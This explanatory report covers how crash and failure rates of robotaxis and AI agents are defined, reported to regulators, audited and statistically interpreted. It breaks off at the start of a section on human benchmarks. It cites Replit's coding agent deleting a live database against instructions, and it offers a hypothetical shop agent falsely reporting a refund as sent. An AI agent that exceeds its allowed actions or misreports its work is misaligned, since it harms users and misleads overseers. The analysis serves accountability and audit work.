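# Verifiable reporting of how and how often autonomous systems fail

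## What a verifiable failure report is and where it can be falsified

A failure report states how often, and in what ways, an autonomous system failed to meet a stated requirement. Robotaxi companies publish crash rates, carmakers file crash reports with regulators, and firms that deploy AI agents make claims about those agents in product documentation and in answers to buyers. The company that reports a figure usually also keeps the records behind it. A report is verifiable when someone who does not trust the company can obtain evidence that would expose the figure if it were false. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) similarly defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood of being true can be judged from evidence and arguments.

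The system is the machine or software whose failures the report is about. The operator is the company that runs the system and reports its failures. An auditor checks the report, a regulator can compel the operator to file one, and the public reads it, usually without access to the underlying evidence.

Systems fall into two main kinds, vehicles and AI agents. An automated driving system does all the driving under set conditions, with no human watching the road. A driver-assistance system (Level 2 on the industry's scale) steers and controls speed under a human's supervision. Cars with driver assistance mostly belong to private owners, so the carmaker, which does the reporting, may never hear of a crash. An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through software tools, such as sending an email or changing a database. The harness, the program that runs the agent and calls its tools,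 usually also writes the agent's log. An agent's mistake often leaves no trace outside that log, whereas a car crash tends to leave traces with other people, such as a police officer or a repair shop.

### One crash on its way to the figure

A fictional robotaxi fleet drives 10 million miles between 1 July and 30 September 2026. Its cars carry no driver, except when staff occasionally drive them for maintenance runs. The operator lists 20 crashes for the period and announces on its website: "We crash twice per million miles." At ten to midnight on 30 September, an empty car from the fleet also scraped a delivery van in a narrow street. Nobody was hurt, and both vehicles drove on. If the scrape is added to the list as the twenty-first crash, the rate rises to 2.1 per million miles, but if the record is lost before it reaches the list, the rate stays at 2.0.

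Financial auditors have names for the ways a figure like this can go wrong. AUASB's *ASA 315 Identifying and Assessing the Risks of Material Misstatement* (2020), the Australian edition of an international auditing standard, lists occurrence (the recorded events happened), completeness (every event that belongs in the record is there), accuracy, cut-off (each event is in the right period), classification and presentation. A company that falsifies its accounts typically overstates revenue and understates liabilities. A failure rate can be falsified in the same two ways, by leaving crashes out of the numerator and by including miles in the denominator that do not belong there. Completeness therefore matters most for the crashes, and occurrence for the miles.

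The operator can first make the figure look better before the scrape happens, when it decides what to count. A crash rate leaves out every failure that ends without a crash. In September 2026 a petitioner alleged to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the form that opened the agency's review, lists four reports of the behaviour and no crashes. If the allegation is right, even an accurately reported crash rate would miss this failure mode.

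An operator can also avoid reporting a crash by counting only crashes in which the system was driving at the moment of impact. This excludes a crash in which the system handed control to a human one second earlier. US rules close that gap. NHTSA's Standing General Order has required named companies to report certain crashes since 2021, and the version now in force, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers a crash if the system was driving at any time in the 30 seconds before it. A written definition with a version number does not stop an operator from defining crashes narrowly, but it lets readers see which crashes are left out.

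Next, somebody has to notice the scrape. A light touch may not trip a crash sensor, and the van's driver may just leave. An operator can keep its count low by fitting poor sensors or leaving their data unread, whether deliberately or through neglect. Under the order, the duty to report begins when a company receives notice of a crash. Notice is defined broadly and includes media reports and lawsuits, but a company that hears nothing has nothing to file. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension* (2026) points out that Ford learned of one fatal crash involving its driver-assistance system from a social media post, two weeks late. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that carries the data, warns that a carmaker with advanced telemetry (data that the car transmits to its maker) may report more crashes than a carmaker without it, simply because it hears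 of more.

The usual test of completeness is to compare the operator's list with a source the operator does not control. NHTSA does some of this. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), a notice about renewing the order, says the agency looks through police reports, media reports and consumer complaints for crashes that companies should have reported. These sources will probably miss minor crashes, such as one that only scrapes a van door.

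Suppose the sensors do detect the scrape and the car's software logs it. The operator controls the log and can later delete or soften the entry. Cryptographic hashes can help expose such changes. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a piece of data, and changing one character of the data changes the hash. If each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, the log becomes a hash chain, and anyone who alters the scrape entry has to recompute every later hash. The operator can do this without being detected unless an outsider already has a checkpoint, a hash of the whole log so far, to compare against.

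A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given piece of data, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. It shows that the key holder signed the entry, but not that the entry is true, since an operator can sign a false entry.

Hash chains and signatures protect a log's integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the entries since the software wrote them. Auditing standards use "integrity" more loosely, to include completeness, but a log can have perfect integrity in the narrower sense and still omit an event such as a scrape. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that no seal on a log can reveal an event that nobody entered. US vehicle operators don't have to use these tools. Some commenters asked NHTSA to require independent verification of the reports, but the agency declined. It held that "cryptographic audit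 ledgers" fall outside an incident-reporting scheme and that verification would delay the reports. It added that it can always open its own investigation.

Once the scrape is in the log, an employee has to decide whether it is reportable. A minor crash of an automated driving system, with no injury, air bag deployment or tow, must be reported to NHTSA if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if the robotaxi struck the other vehicle, or if no other vehicle was involved. An employee who estimates the damage to the van's door at $900 and writes that the van hit the robotaxi therefore keeps the scrape from being reported to NHTSA, and each judgement may look defensible on its own.

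A cruder method is to change the label on the system. Damage-only crashes must be reported for automated driving systems but not for driver assistance, and NHTSA found that companies had misclassified each type of system as the other under earlier versions of the order. The agency does not allege intent. The label matters because NHTSA expects 5,425 crash reports a year for automated driving systems, and 2,615 of those are in a less serious class that does not have to be reported for driver assistance. An auditor can check such decisions only if the operator keeps records of the crashes it decided not to report, with the evidence and the reason for each.

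The count of failures can also be falsified. If an operator dates crashes by the morning on which an employee reviews them, a crash at ten to midnight on September 30 moves into October and the next quarter. An operator can also merge two scrapes on the same night into a single "event". Merging is not dishonest in itself. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of 487 records of incidents and vulnerabilities involving AI agents and other autonomous systems, gives a whole campaign one record however many victims it had. It states its rules for merging and splitting, and without them the number 487 would mean little. NHTSA's charts can overcount, because two companies may report the same crash, which is then counted twice if the agency cannot match the reports.

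The denominator is easier to inflate. Adding 1 million miles of staff driving to 10 million miles lowers the rate for 20 crashes from 2 to about 1.8 per million miles, without changing any crash record. Companies do not have to give NHTSA their mileage, and in May 2026 NHTSA declined to ask for it because, it said, the order was designed to give early warning, not to compare companies. Anyone who wants to calculate a rate must therefore get the mileage elsewhere, usually from the operator. For AI agents, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends a log that links each task to the system's configuration, the exposure (the amount of use over which failures are counted) and what the agent did. An auditor could then get both the failure count and the exposure from one record, but whoever controls that record also controls both numbers.

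Finally, the operator publishes, and it can pick its best quarter or its easiest city. It can also withhold detail. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three fields of a crash report confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was within the conditions its maker designed the system for, and the narrative. For the scrape, a reader would learn who hit whom from the narrative.

Operators of AI agents often publish nothing about their failures. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), data on real agent failures are scarce and will probably remain so because of reputational concerns, and the public hears mainly about dramatic cases, such as a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a live database. If an operator announces the scope and dates of its reports in advance, readers can tell when it leaves out a bad quarter, but they have no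 such check on an operator that has never published anything.

### The four parts of an auditable claim

Zhao and colleagues propose a test that a claim has to pass before anybody opens a log. They call a claim about an AI agent auditable when it specifies four things:

- the policy that the agent must meet, and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that the check requires, which the auditor must be able to obtain and each of which has a named writer
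- the decision rule that leads from the records to a verdict

The operator and the auditor agree on all four before the check. Otherwise, the operator could look at the records first and then choose a definition of "crash" that excludes the scrape. The claim "Our agent is safe" fails the test before anyone reads a record.

The writers are named because the value of a record depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it. The PCAOB, the US body that oversees company audits, applies the same principle in its evidence standard, *AS 1105*. The standard generally treats evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company as more reliable than evidence from inside it. Auditors who use the company's own data must test whether the data are accurate and complete, or test the company's controls over them.

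An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action in scope met the policy. The claim is contradicted if the required records establish even one authentic violation. It is supported if each action conforms and there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a firm that says "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. Their rewritten claim covers emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026, and it requires each one to have a prior approval recorded on a separate authorization server. One email went to a press address with only a confirmation in the agent's own chat window. The mail gateway logged the delivery, but the server held no approval. If the server's log is complete, this one email is enough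 to contradict the claim. For another email, the claim is undecidable because the server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration, and an approval may have been lost with it. Zhao and colleagues invented these records for teaching and have not tested the method, so the case explains the definition but does not show that auditors do better with it.

The undecidable verdict can reward an operator for losing records, because an operator that expects a contradiction is better off if the decisive log disappears. Zhao and colleagues want the auditor to report a lost log as a separate finding, but they leave open whether a gap in the records should ever count as a violation. If a published failure rate is undecidable, it should give the public no more confidence than if no rate had been published.

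### The fleet's claim, rewritten

The claim "We crash twice per million miles" doesn't define a crash, specify a period or identify any records. One auditable version would be that the fleet's cars drove at least 10 million miles under the automated driving system from July to September 2026, and that the operator's list of 20 crashes includes every crash during those miles.

| Part | Entry for the fleet |
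|---|---|
| Policy and version | A crash is any event that meets the crash criteria of the Third Amended Standing General Order, whether or not the operator had notice of it |
| Actions and period | All driving by the automated driving system on US public roads, 1 July to 30 September 2026; a crash belongs to the day of impact, and counts if the system was driving at any time in the 30 seconds before |
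| Records and writers | Vehicle logs (the cars' software, which the operator controls); crash list, closed on 31 October (the operator); police reports (the police); damage claims (the insurer); odometer readings at the start and end of the quarter (an outside inspector) |
| Decision rule | Contradicted if the records establish a crash in scope that is not on the list, or fewer than 10 million miles. Supported if there is evidence that no crash in scope is missing and that the miles reach 10 million. Otherwise undecidable |

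The rewritten claim is narrower than the slogan. It excludes the lightest contacts and all speeding, and it covers only one past quarter. It also states the crashes and the miles separately, because extra miles could offset an extra crash in a combined rate. The odometers give only an upper limit on the miles, because they also count maintenance runs.

The verdict now depends on who else recorded the scrape. If the van's driver went to the police, who noted an empty robotaxi, and the insurer paid $1,600 for the door, then two outside records establish a crash in scope. Because that crash is not on the list, the claim is contradicted. If the only trace is the insurer's payment, and the vehicle log for that night is missing, nobody can tell whether the system or a member of staff was driving. The verdict is then undecidable, and the auditor asks for the log. If the van's driver did shrug and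 leave, and the car's software logged nothing, all five records will be consistent with the operator's claim. The claim is still undecidable, because police reports and insurance claims do not capture every scraped door, so these records can contradict the claim but cannot confirm it.

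## What counts as a failure

The fleet's rewritten claim counts crashes and nothing else, but a crash is only one of six kinds of event that reports on automated driving count:

- A crash is a physical impact. NHTSA's Standing General Order counts impacts that cause, or allegedly cause, damage, injury or death, including an impact between two other vehicles that the automated car helped to bring about.
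- A near miss is an event that almost became a crash. "Almost" is hard to measure, so companies and regulators often count a stand-in, such as hard braking.
- A disengagement is the end of automated driving, whether a human or the system ends it.
- An intervention is an act by a human, in the car or at a remote desk, who helps, corrects or replaces the system because it is not coping.
- A rule violation is a breach of traffic law, such as passing a stopped school bus, whether or not anyone was in danger.
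- A serious incident is an event whose harm passes a stated threshold, such as a death or a trip to hospital.

Suppose the fleet runs in California, where its operator also tests new software in separate cars, each with a test driver at the wheel. Eight things happen in the last week of September 2026.

| Event | Crash | Near miss | Disengagement | Intervention | Rule violation | Serious incident |
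|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car scrapes the delivery van | 1 | | | | | |
| Driverless car brakes hard for a pedestrian on a 40 mph road and stops in time | | 1 | | | | |
| Driverless car waits at roadworks until a remote worker suggests a path | | | | 1 | | |
| Driverless car stops in a traffic lane until staff come and drive it away | | | 1 | 1 | | |
| Driverless car makes an illegal turn in front of a police officer | | | | | 1 | |
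| Test driver takes over at the end of a shift | | | 1 | | | |
| Test driver takes over after a laser sensor cuts out | | | 1 | 1 | | |
| Test driver takes over as the car drifts towards a cyclist | | 1 | 1 | 1 | | |
| Count for the week | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The operator can truthfully report any number from zero to four. There are four disengagements and four interventions, but only three events count as both. Some of these events may not be failures. The end of a shift isn't evidence about the software, and stopping for a pedestrian is correct behavior unless the car could have detected the pedestrian sooner.

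### California's disengagement reports

For about a decade, the best-known failure figures for automated cars were disengagement counts, which companies testing in California filed every year with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The old rule defined a disengagement more narrowly than the list above does. It covered only cases where automated driving ended because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take over at once.

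Google had to decide what safety required, and its decision could greatly change the count. Its *Self-Driving Car Testing Report on Disengagements of Autonomous Mode* (2015) explains that the cars left automated mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons. Google reported 341 disengagements over about 14 months. It used a simulator to judge how much these takeovers mattered for safety, and concluded that 13 of them had prevented contact with another object.

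California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules describes the old reporting duty as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. That is broader than the old rule's own description, and Google clearly did not read the duty that way. If the regulator and the companies disagreed about what to count, comparisons between companies' counts were never reliable.

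Companies also had an incentive to lower the count by testing on easy roads, or by telling their drivers to wait longer before stepping in, which is dangerous. The count also made a company with cautious drivers look worse than one with bold drivers.

The California DMV's first draft of the new rules, in April 2025, kept disengagement reports. Companies as a group opposed them, arguing that reports of disengagements, system failures and stranded cars largely cover the same situation, in which the system stops driving. They also argued that disengagements have the weakest link to safety because drivers so often take over for routine reasons. The DMV accepted these arguments in its December 2025 *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* and replaced disengagement reports with system failure reports.

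### What California counts now

The DMV adopted the new rules on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announces system failures, immobilisations and hard braking as new safety metrics, alongside data on miles driven. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines them. The testing rules described here are separate from the rules for commercial service. Companies report every month, and the new duties start 120 days after the rules take effect, which means late August 2026 if the count begins on the day of adoption.

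The full name of the first measure is "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving, which includes steering, braking, and watching and responding to the road, but not choosing the destination. A system failure is a malfunction, in the automated driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the system "from reliably performing its portion" of that task on a sustained basis. Degraded performance can count as a failure. A company must report each case in which a test driver took over in response to such a failure, with the time, the place and a plain-language account of the cause. It may not omit a case on the grounds that a simulation predicts nothing bad would have happened, which is one way a company could have shrunk its count under the old rule.

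The weak point is the word "malfunction", which clearly covers the failed laser sensor in the example but may not cover the drift towards the cyclist. In that case, every sensor may have worked, and the software may have run exactly as its engineers wrote it and still misjudged the gap. The DMV's list of causes includes "software issue" and "actions of other road users", which suggests that it wants more than broken parts reported. But an operator could argue that a misjudgement is not a malfunction, and report one system failure for the week instead of two.

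Under the old rule, both takeovers belonged in the report, whatever the cause. The change therefore removes the longer list, which an outsider could have used to check the shorter one. The California DMV can still demand information about particular incidents, but it has to know which ones to ask about.

An immobilisation is the equivalent measure for driverless cars. It occurs when a car stops in an active traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. The company reports how long the car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether it was on rail tracks, among other details. If a driverless car detects a fault and pulls over to the kerb, that does not count as an immobilisation, even if a tow truck has to collect the car. The breakdown appears in neither report, because system failures count only when a test driver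 takes over.

The rule is less clear about the car at the roadworks. A remote assistant gives a car information or a new goal while the system keeps driving, whereas a remote driver steers and brakes in real time. The definition of an immobilisation mentions only the remote driver. But the reporting form lists "moved by command issued by the remote assistant" as one way of clearing the lane, so two companies could fill in the form differently in good faith.

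Braking counts as hard if the system brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity, for at least half a second, and the car loses at least 3 metres per second (6.7 mph). The road must also have a posted limit of 35 mph or more. On such a road, braking at 6 metres per second squared for exactly half a second just qualifies.

The California DMV settled on these thresholds after companies commented. It wanted to avoid counting harmless manoeuvres that would make a responsive car look unsafe, and it argued that unexpected braking is more dangerous on faster roads. As a result, the measure misses slow city streets, where robotaxis encounter many pedestrians. If the pedestrian in the example had stepped out on a 25 mph street, the count would be zero. But a braking threshold leaves much less to the operator's judgement than "malfunction" does, and anyone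 with the car's speed data can recompute the count. The company must also report how the system classified whatever it was braking for, including "no recognized object", which helps to separate a good stop from a phantom one.

Companies must also report the miles each test vehicle drove in automated mode. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see an automated car break a traffic law. The notice is an unproven allegation, but it is the only one of these records that originates outside the company.

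If the testing rules applied to every car in the example, the week would produce one or two system failures, one immobilisation, one hard-braking event and one police notice. The scrape would go into a separate crash report, for which California uses the federal criteria.

### The federal crash thresholds

The Standing General Order covers only crashes that occur on public roads and fall within its 30-second window. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) sets out what the company must then do, which depends on the crash's outcome and the type of system. A "vulnerable road user" is someone outside a car, such as a pedestrian or cyclist.

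| Outcome | Automated driving system | Driver assistance (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, air bag deployment, or a vulnerable road user struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| None of these, but a vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report |
| None of these, but damage probably above $1,000, no other vehicle involved, or the automated car struck something | Monthly report | No report |
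| Anything lighter | No report | No report |

NHTSA justifies the stricter reporting duties for automated driving systems by their greater control over the car. The difference in duties affects comparisons between the two sets of data, because the federal files include only fairly severe Level 2 crashes but many minor crashes of automated driving systems.

Under the third amendment, in force since 16 June 2025, companies no longer have to report every crash of an automated driving system, however minor, or a Level 2 crash solely because a vehicle was towed. They now have five days instead of one to report deaths, hospital cases and crashes in which a vulnerable road user was struck. The earlier rule covered any crash "involving" such a user, so a cyclist who falls while swerving out of the way no longer triggers a five-day report on that ground alone. The amendment also ended most duplicate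 reports, cut the number of fields, and replaced the scheduled ten-day update with a duty to update certain fields when new information arrives.

NHTSA argues that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff on call at weekends, although the agency often did not follow up for several days. It expects companies to spend 19,208 hours a year on the reports, down from 31,319. That seems a reasonable trade for an agency that uses the reports to alert it to problems. But it makes trends harder to measure, because a fall in reported crashes after June 2025 may come from the new thresholds rather than better driving.

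Companies no longer have to file a monthly report when they have nothing to report, and this small change makes the reporting harder to verify. A missing report can now mean that a company had no reportable crashes, or that it had some and did not file. Under the old rule, a company that falsely reported having no crashes had at least made a statement that someone could later disprove. California still requires a company to tell the DMV when it has had no system failures, immobilisations or braking events in a month.

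NHTSA's approval to collect data under the order came up for renewal in 2026. The agency asked for comments in March, received 14, and decided to keep the order as it was. On 26 May it published a notice asking the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that approves federal data collection, to extend the approval for another three years.

Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Public Comments* (2026), from a carmakers' trade group, asks NHTSA to end Level 2 reporting, exclude minor damage, and shorten the 30-second window to five seconds. The group mainly objects to the workload. About half of new cars in model year 2025 offered hands-on Level 2 steering, and a carmaker has to examine every crash it hears of to find out whether the order applies. From 2018 to 2022, carmakers sent NHTSA about 18,000 claims and notices a year under an older reporting rule, compared with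 the 3,704 Level 2 crash reports a year that NHTSA now expects. The group adds that sensors are expensive, so even a small bump can cost more than $1,000.

The workload is real, and it will grow. But NHTSA gives reasons to doubt the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's other claim, that without the order the agency would still get good data on Level 2 systems from the older rule and from consumer complaints. Reports under the older rule don't identify which cars had driver assistance, so nobody could use them to count Level 2 crashes. They also arrive only quarterly, and a company files one only after somebody has made a claim or alleged a defect.

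Other commenters supported renewing the order or wanted it expanded. AAMVA, the association of state motor vehicle administrators, pointed out that the order is the only current mandatory federal scheme of its kind. Consumer Reports calls mandatory incident reporting essential in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. Commenters also proposed changes to the definition of a crash, the list of companies that must report, and the "notice" that triggers the duty to report.

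The main argument for widening the order is that a crash threshold misses failures that don't involve a crash. Of the eight events in the example, NHTSA would receive a report of only the scrape. A fleet whose cars regularly become stranded in traffic could have no crashes on its federal record. NHTSA answered that most of the proposed changes would alter the scope and nature of the order. That is true, but it doesn't show that the extra events are unimportant.

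### What counts as an AI incident

Researchers who study AI agents, unlike lawmakers, mostly ask what went wrong inside the task. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) read records of systems in which several agents work together and sorted the failures into 14 modes, in three groups: poor system design, poor coordination between agents, and weak checking of the result. For example, an agent may repeat a step it has already done, ignore what another agent told it, or stop before the work is finished. One run can show several modes, so adding up the modes doesn't give the number of failed tasks.

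Lawmakers mostly ask who got hurt. Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
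- serious harm to property or the environment

Because this definition includes breaches of fundamental rights, a hiring system that unlawfully rejects women can cause a serious incident without injuring anyone.

SB 53, California's 2025 law on the developers of the most powerful AI models, sets a much higher bar. It defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four things. The first two are a death or bodily injury caused by tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and one caused by a loss of control over the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth, which does not require harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a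 way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Replit's coding agent deleted a live database despite an instruction to change nothing. A researcher would record the disobeyed instruction as a failure. Under the EU definition, the deletion counts only if the lost data amount to serious harm to property, which is open to dispute. It is not an incident under SB 53, because nobody was injured and the damage was far below a billion dollars.

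So the absence of reportable incidents is very weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent could get one task in five wrong for a year without causing an incident under either law. The legal definitions are meant to bring grave events to a regulator's attention, and a regulator that received a report of every minor error would soon stop reading the reports. An operator that wants to publish a failure rate can't use these definitions. It needs a requirement for each task and a count of the tasks that didn't meet it.

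### Three hard cases

#### A takeover just before impact

Suppose a driver-assistance system switches itself off eight seconds before a bend. The driver reacts too late, the car hits a barrier and the air bags deploy. The carmaker has to report the crash under the 30-second window, but not under the five-second window that carmakers want. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation takes the five-second figure from a United Nations vehicle regulation, and matching that regulation would spare companies from following two sets of rules. But eight seconds gives a driver who was only half paying attention little time to react, and the system's switching off very plausibly contributed to the crash.

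A long window also includes crashes that have nothing to do with automation. If a driver switches the system off, turns into a side street and hits a tree 25 seconds later, that crash is reported too, so the number of reported crashes is not the number that the system caused. The long window is still better for verification, because an auditor can look up whether the system was on in the 30 seconds before a crash, if the car kept a record, while the operator can dispute the cause of every crash.

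#### A crash under remote control

Suppose a robotaxi gets stuck, a remote driver takes over, and two minutes later the remote driver steers it into a parked car. The federal order, on its plain terms, doesn't cover the crash because the automated driving system had been off for more than 30 seconds. The fleet's rewritten claim, which covers only driving by the automated system, also excludes it. If a remote assistant had only suggested the path and the system had driven it, both would include the crash, even though a human would still have made the mistake.

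If a claim covers only automated mode, an operator could improve its reported failure rate by handing the hardest streets to remote drivers. The California DMV defines automated mode as the time when the automated system performs the driving task, so both the crashes and the miles under remote driving should be excluded, but the miles that remain would be easier. Passengers in a driverless taxi probably don't care whether the system or a remote driver was steering. A better claim would cover the whole service and list crashes and miles under remote driving separately.

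#### A task reported as done that was not

A customer asks a shop's AI agent for a $40 refund. The agent replies that it has sent the money and closes the case, but the payment system shows no refund. Cemri and colleagues would classify this as stopping too early or failing to check the work. Neither law would normally treat it as an incident. SB 53's clause on deception doesn't apply because it concerns models that deceive their developer to escape monitoring, and this agent misled a customer.

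This failure is particularly bad for a published failure rate because it is recorded as a success. If the operator calculates the rate from cases that the agent marked as unresolved, an agent that admits it could not send the refund scores worse than one that falsely claims it did. The definition of failure must therefore depend on whether the task's intended result occurred, here a refund in the payment system's own ledger, and not on the agent's closing message.

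## How a failure rate is calculated and compared

Once a failure is defined, the operator counts the failures (k) and divides by the exposure (T) to estimate the failure rate, k/T. The fleet's 20 crashes in 10 million miles give a rate of 2.0 crashes per million miles.

Calculating a failure rate takes only a simple division, but interpreting it is harder, partly because the number of failures varies by chance. The same cars, driving just as well for another quarter, might crash 15 times or 26.

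### The interval around a rate

The usual model for such counts is the Poisson distribution, which applies if failures happen independently and at a constant rate. If the true rate is λ, the expected number of failures is m = λT, and the probability of exactly k failures is e^(−m) × m^k / k!.

The exact 95% interval contains the rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. Its lower end comes from m = 12.2 expected crashes, at which 20 or more would happen only 2.5% of the time. Its upper end comes from m = 30.9, at which 20 or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both by 10 million miles gives an interval of 1.2 to 3.1 crashes per million miles.

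Adding the scraped van moves the interval only slightly, to 1.3–3.2, so nobody could tell from the rate that one crash was missing. The interval accounts only for chance, so if the operator had left half its crashes off the list, the interval would be narrower and wrong.

Intervals are most useful when counts are small. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles for the robotaxi company Waymo, over 7.14 million miles to October 2023. The company's figure to June 2026 is 0.67, more than 60% higher. This difference is not evidence that the cars got worse, because the early figure is based on about three crashes and its interval, 0.09 to 1.2, includes the later figure.

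Crashes with a common cause violate the model's assumption that crashes are independent. If one bad map update causes five cars to hit the same bollard, those five crashes provide less information about the long-run rate than five unrelated ones would, so the interval should be wider than the one the formula gives.

### When nothing has failed

An operator with no failures can still put an upper limit on its failure rate. At a rate λ over exposure T, the probability of no failures is e^(−λT). Setting this to 5% gives λT = ln 20, or about 3, so the operator can be 95% confident that its rate is below 3/T. If nobody died in the fleet's 10 million miles, the operator can be 95% confident that its death rate is below 30 per 100 million miles. This limit is very weak, because the rate for American drivers is a little over 1.

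In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied this reasoning to road deaths. They took the human rate as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Setting 3/T equal to that rate makes T about 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to drive that far.

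The distance a fleet must drive to show that it matches human drivers depends on which drivers it is compared with. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate at 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, a range that changes the required distance only modestly. Location matters more. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) found that drivers on surface streets in Memphis had fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston, and that a national average overstates Boston's risk threefold. To be compared with a rate as low as Boston's, the fleet would need to drive more than 800 million miles.

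One death also raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has long studied the safety of automated cars, told The New Republic in *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that Waymo would need a billion miles before anyone knows how fatalities turn out. The arithmetic roughly supports that. Human drivers would cause about 11 deaths in a billion miles, so five or fewer deaths over that distance could be enough to show that a fleet does better. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by June 2026, and it agrees that fatal crashes are still too rare for a direct comparison.

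The zero-failure limit also helps in judging claims of a 100% reduction. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in both Los Angeles and Atlanta. It drove 67 million miles in Los Angeles, so the upper limit on its crash rate there is 0.045 per million miles, below the human rate of 0.15. It drove only 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, so the limit there is 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance and could easily have had none. The result is therefore good evidence that Waymo has fewer of these crashes than human drivers in Los Angeles, but almost no evidence that it does in Atlanta.

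### How correct arithmetic can mislead

A rate can be accurate to the last crash and still give readers the wrong idea.

The most common way to make a misleading comparison is to mix road types. In 2025, 63% of the miles that Tesla's driver-assistance system drove in North America were on highways, compared with 46% of the miles in manually driven Teslas with modern safety features. Suppose, for illustration, that both kinds of driving produce 0.1 crashes per million miles on highways and 0.3 elsewhere. The system would then average 0.174 crashes per million miles and the manual drivers 0.208, so the system would look about 16% safer even though both are equally safe on each type of road.

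Critics can make the same mistake in reverse. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, reports that crashes with Tesla's system grew faster than the miles driven with it, and that the share of those miles driven off the highway rose from 36% to 42%. With the illustrative rates above, that shift alone raises the overall rate by 7%. Some of the apparent decline in safety may therefore reflect a change in where people use the system.

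Pooling software versions hides changes over time. The fleet's 20 crashes could be 15 in 9 million miles on old software and 5 in the 1 million miles since an update. The pooled rate would still be 2.0 per million miles, but the current software's rate would be 5. Waymo pools all its versions, and says in the FAQ on its data page that splitting the miles would leave too few crashes to analyse and that recent miles dominate the total anyway. Both points are fair, and outsiders can partly undo the pooling by subtracting one data release from the next. The December 2025 figures imply about 122 injury crashes in 170.7 million miles, and the June 2026 figures about 183 in 271.3 million. The added miles, which include Atlanta for the first time, had a rate of about 0.6 per million, somewhat lower than the earlier 0.71.

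The overall rate can also improve while one kind of crash becomes more frequent. Suppose the fleet doubles its mileage in the next quarter:

| | July to September | October to December |
|---|---|---|
| Miles | 10 million | 20 million |
| Crashes with cyclists | 2 (0.2 per million) | 8 (0.4 per million) |
| All other crashes | 18 (1.8 per million) | 22 (1.1 per million) |
| All crashes | 20 (2.0 per million) | 30 (1.5 per million) |

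The operator can announce a 25% improvement in a quarter when its cars hit cyclists twice as often per mile. The increase in cyclist crashes may be due to chance. If the risk had not changed, eight or more of the ten crashes would still fall in the busier quarter about 30% of the time. The crash counts won't be enough to show whether the risk rose any time soon, which is a reason to read the eight crash reports.

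Waymo's data show a similar pattern. Between the two releases, its overall injury rate fell from 0.71 to 0.67, but injuries in secondary crashes, which follow from an earlier collision, rose from 11 to 23. The rate of these crashes over the added miles was almost twice the previous rate. Chance would produce an increase that large about one time in ten, and Waymo's cars still had 59% fewer of these crashes than the human benchmark. But even a real increase would barely change the overall injury rate.

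An operator that can choose which period to report can advertise a lower crash rate without becoming safer. Suppose a fleet drives 3.3 million miles a month and its true rate stays at 2.0 crashes per million miles all year. There is about a 70% chance that at least one month will have three crashes or fewer, and the operator could then advertise that month's rate of 0.9 or lower.

A failure rate also depends on how severe an event must be to count. In 41% of the Waymo crashes in the federal files, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. A count made up mostly of such contacts is a poor measure of injuries, but a count of serious injuries may include only a few events. Either count can be reported honestly, which is another reason to settle the definition of a failure in advance.

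### Finding a fair human benchmark

Human crash rates come mainly from police reports, and two mistakes are easy to make with them.

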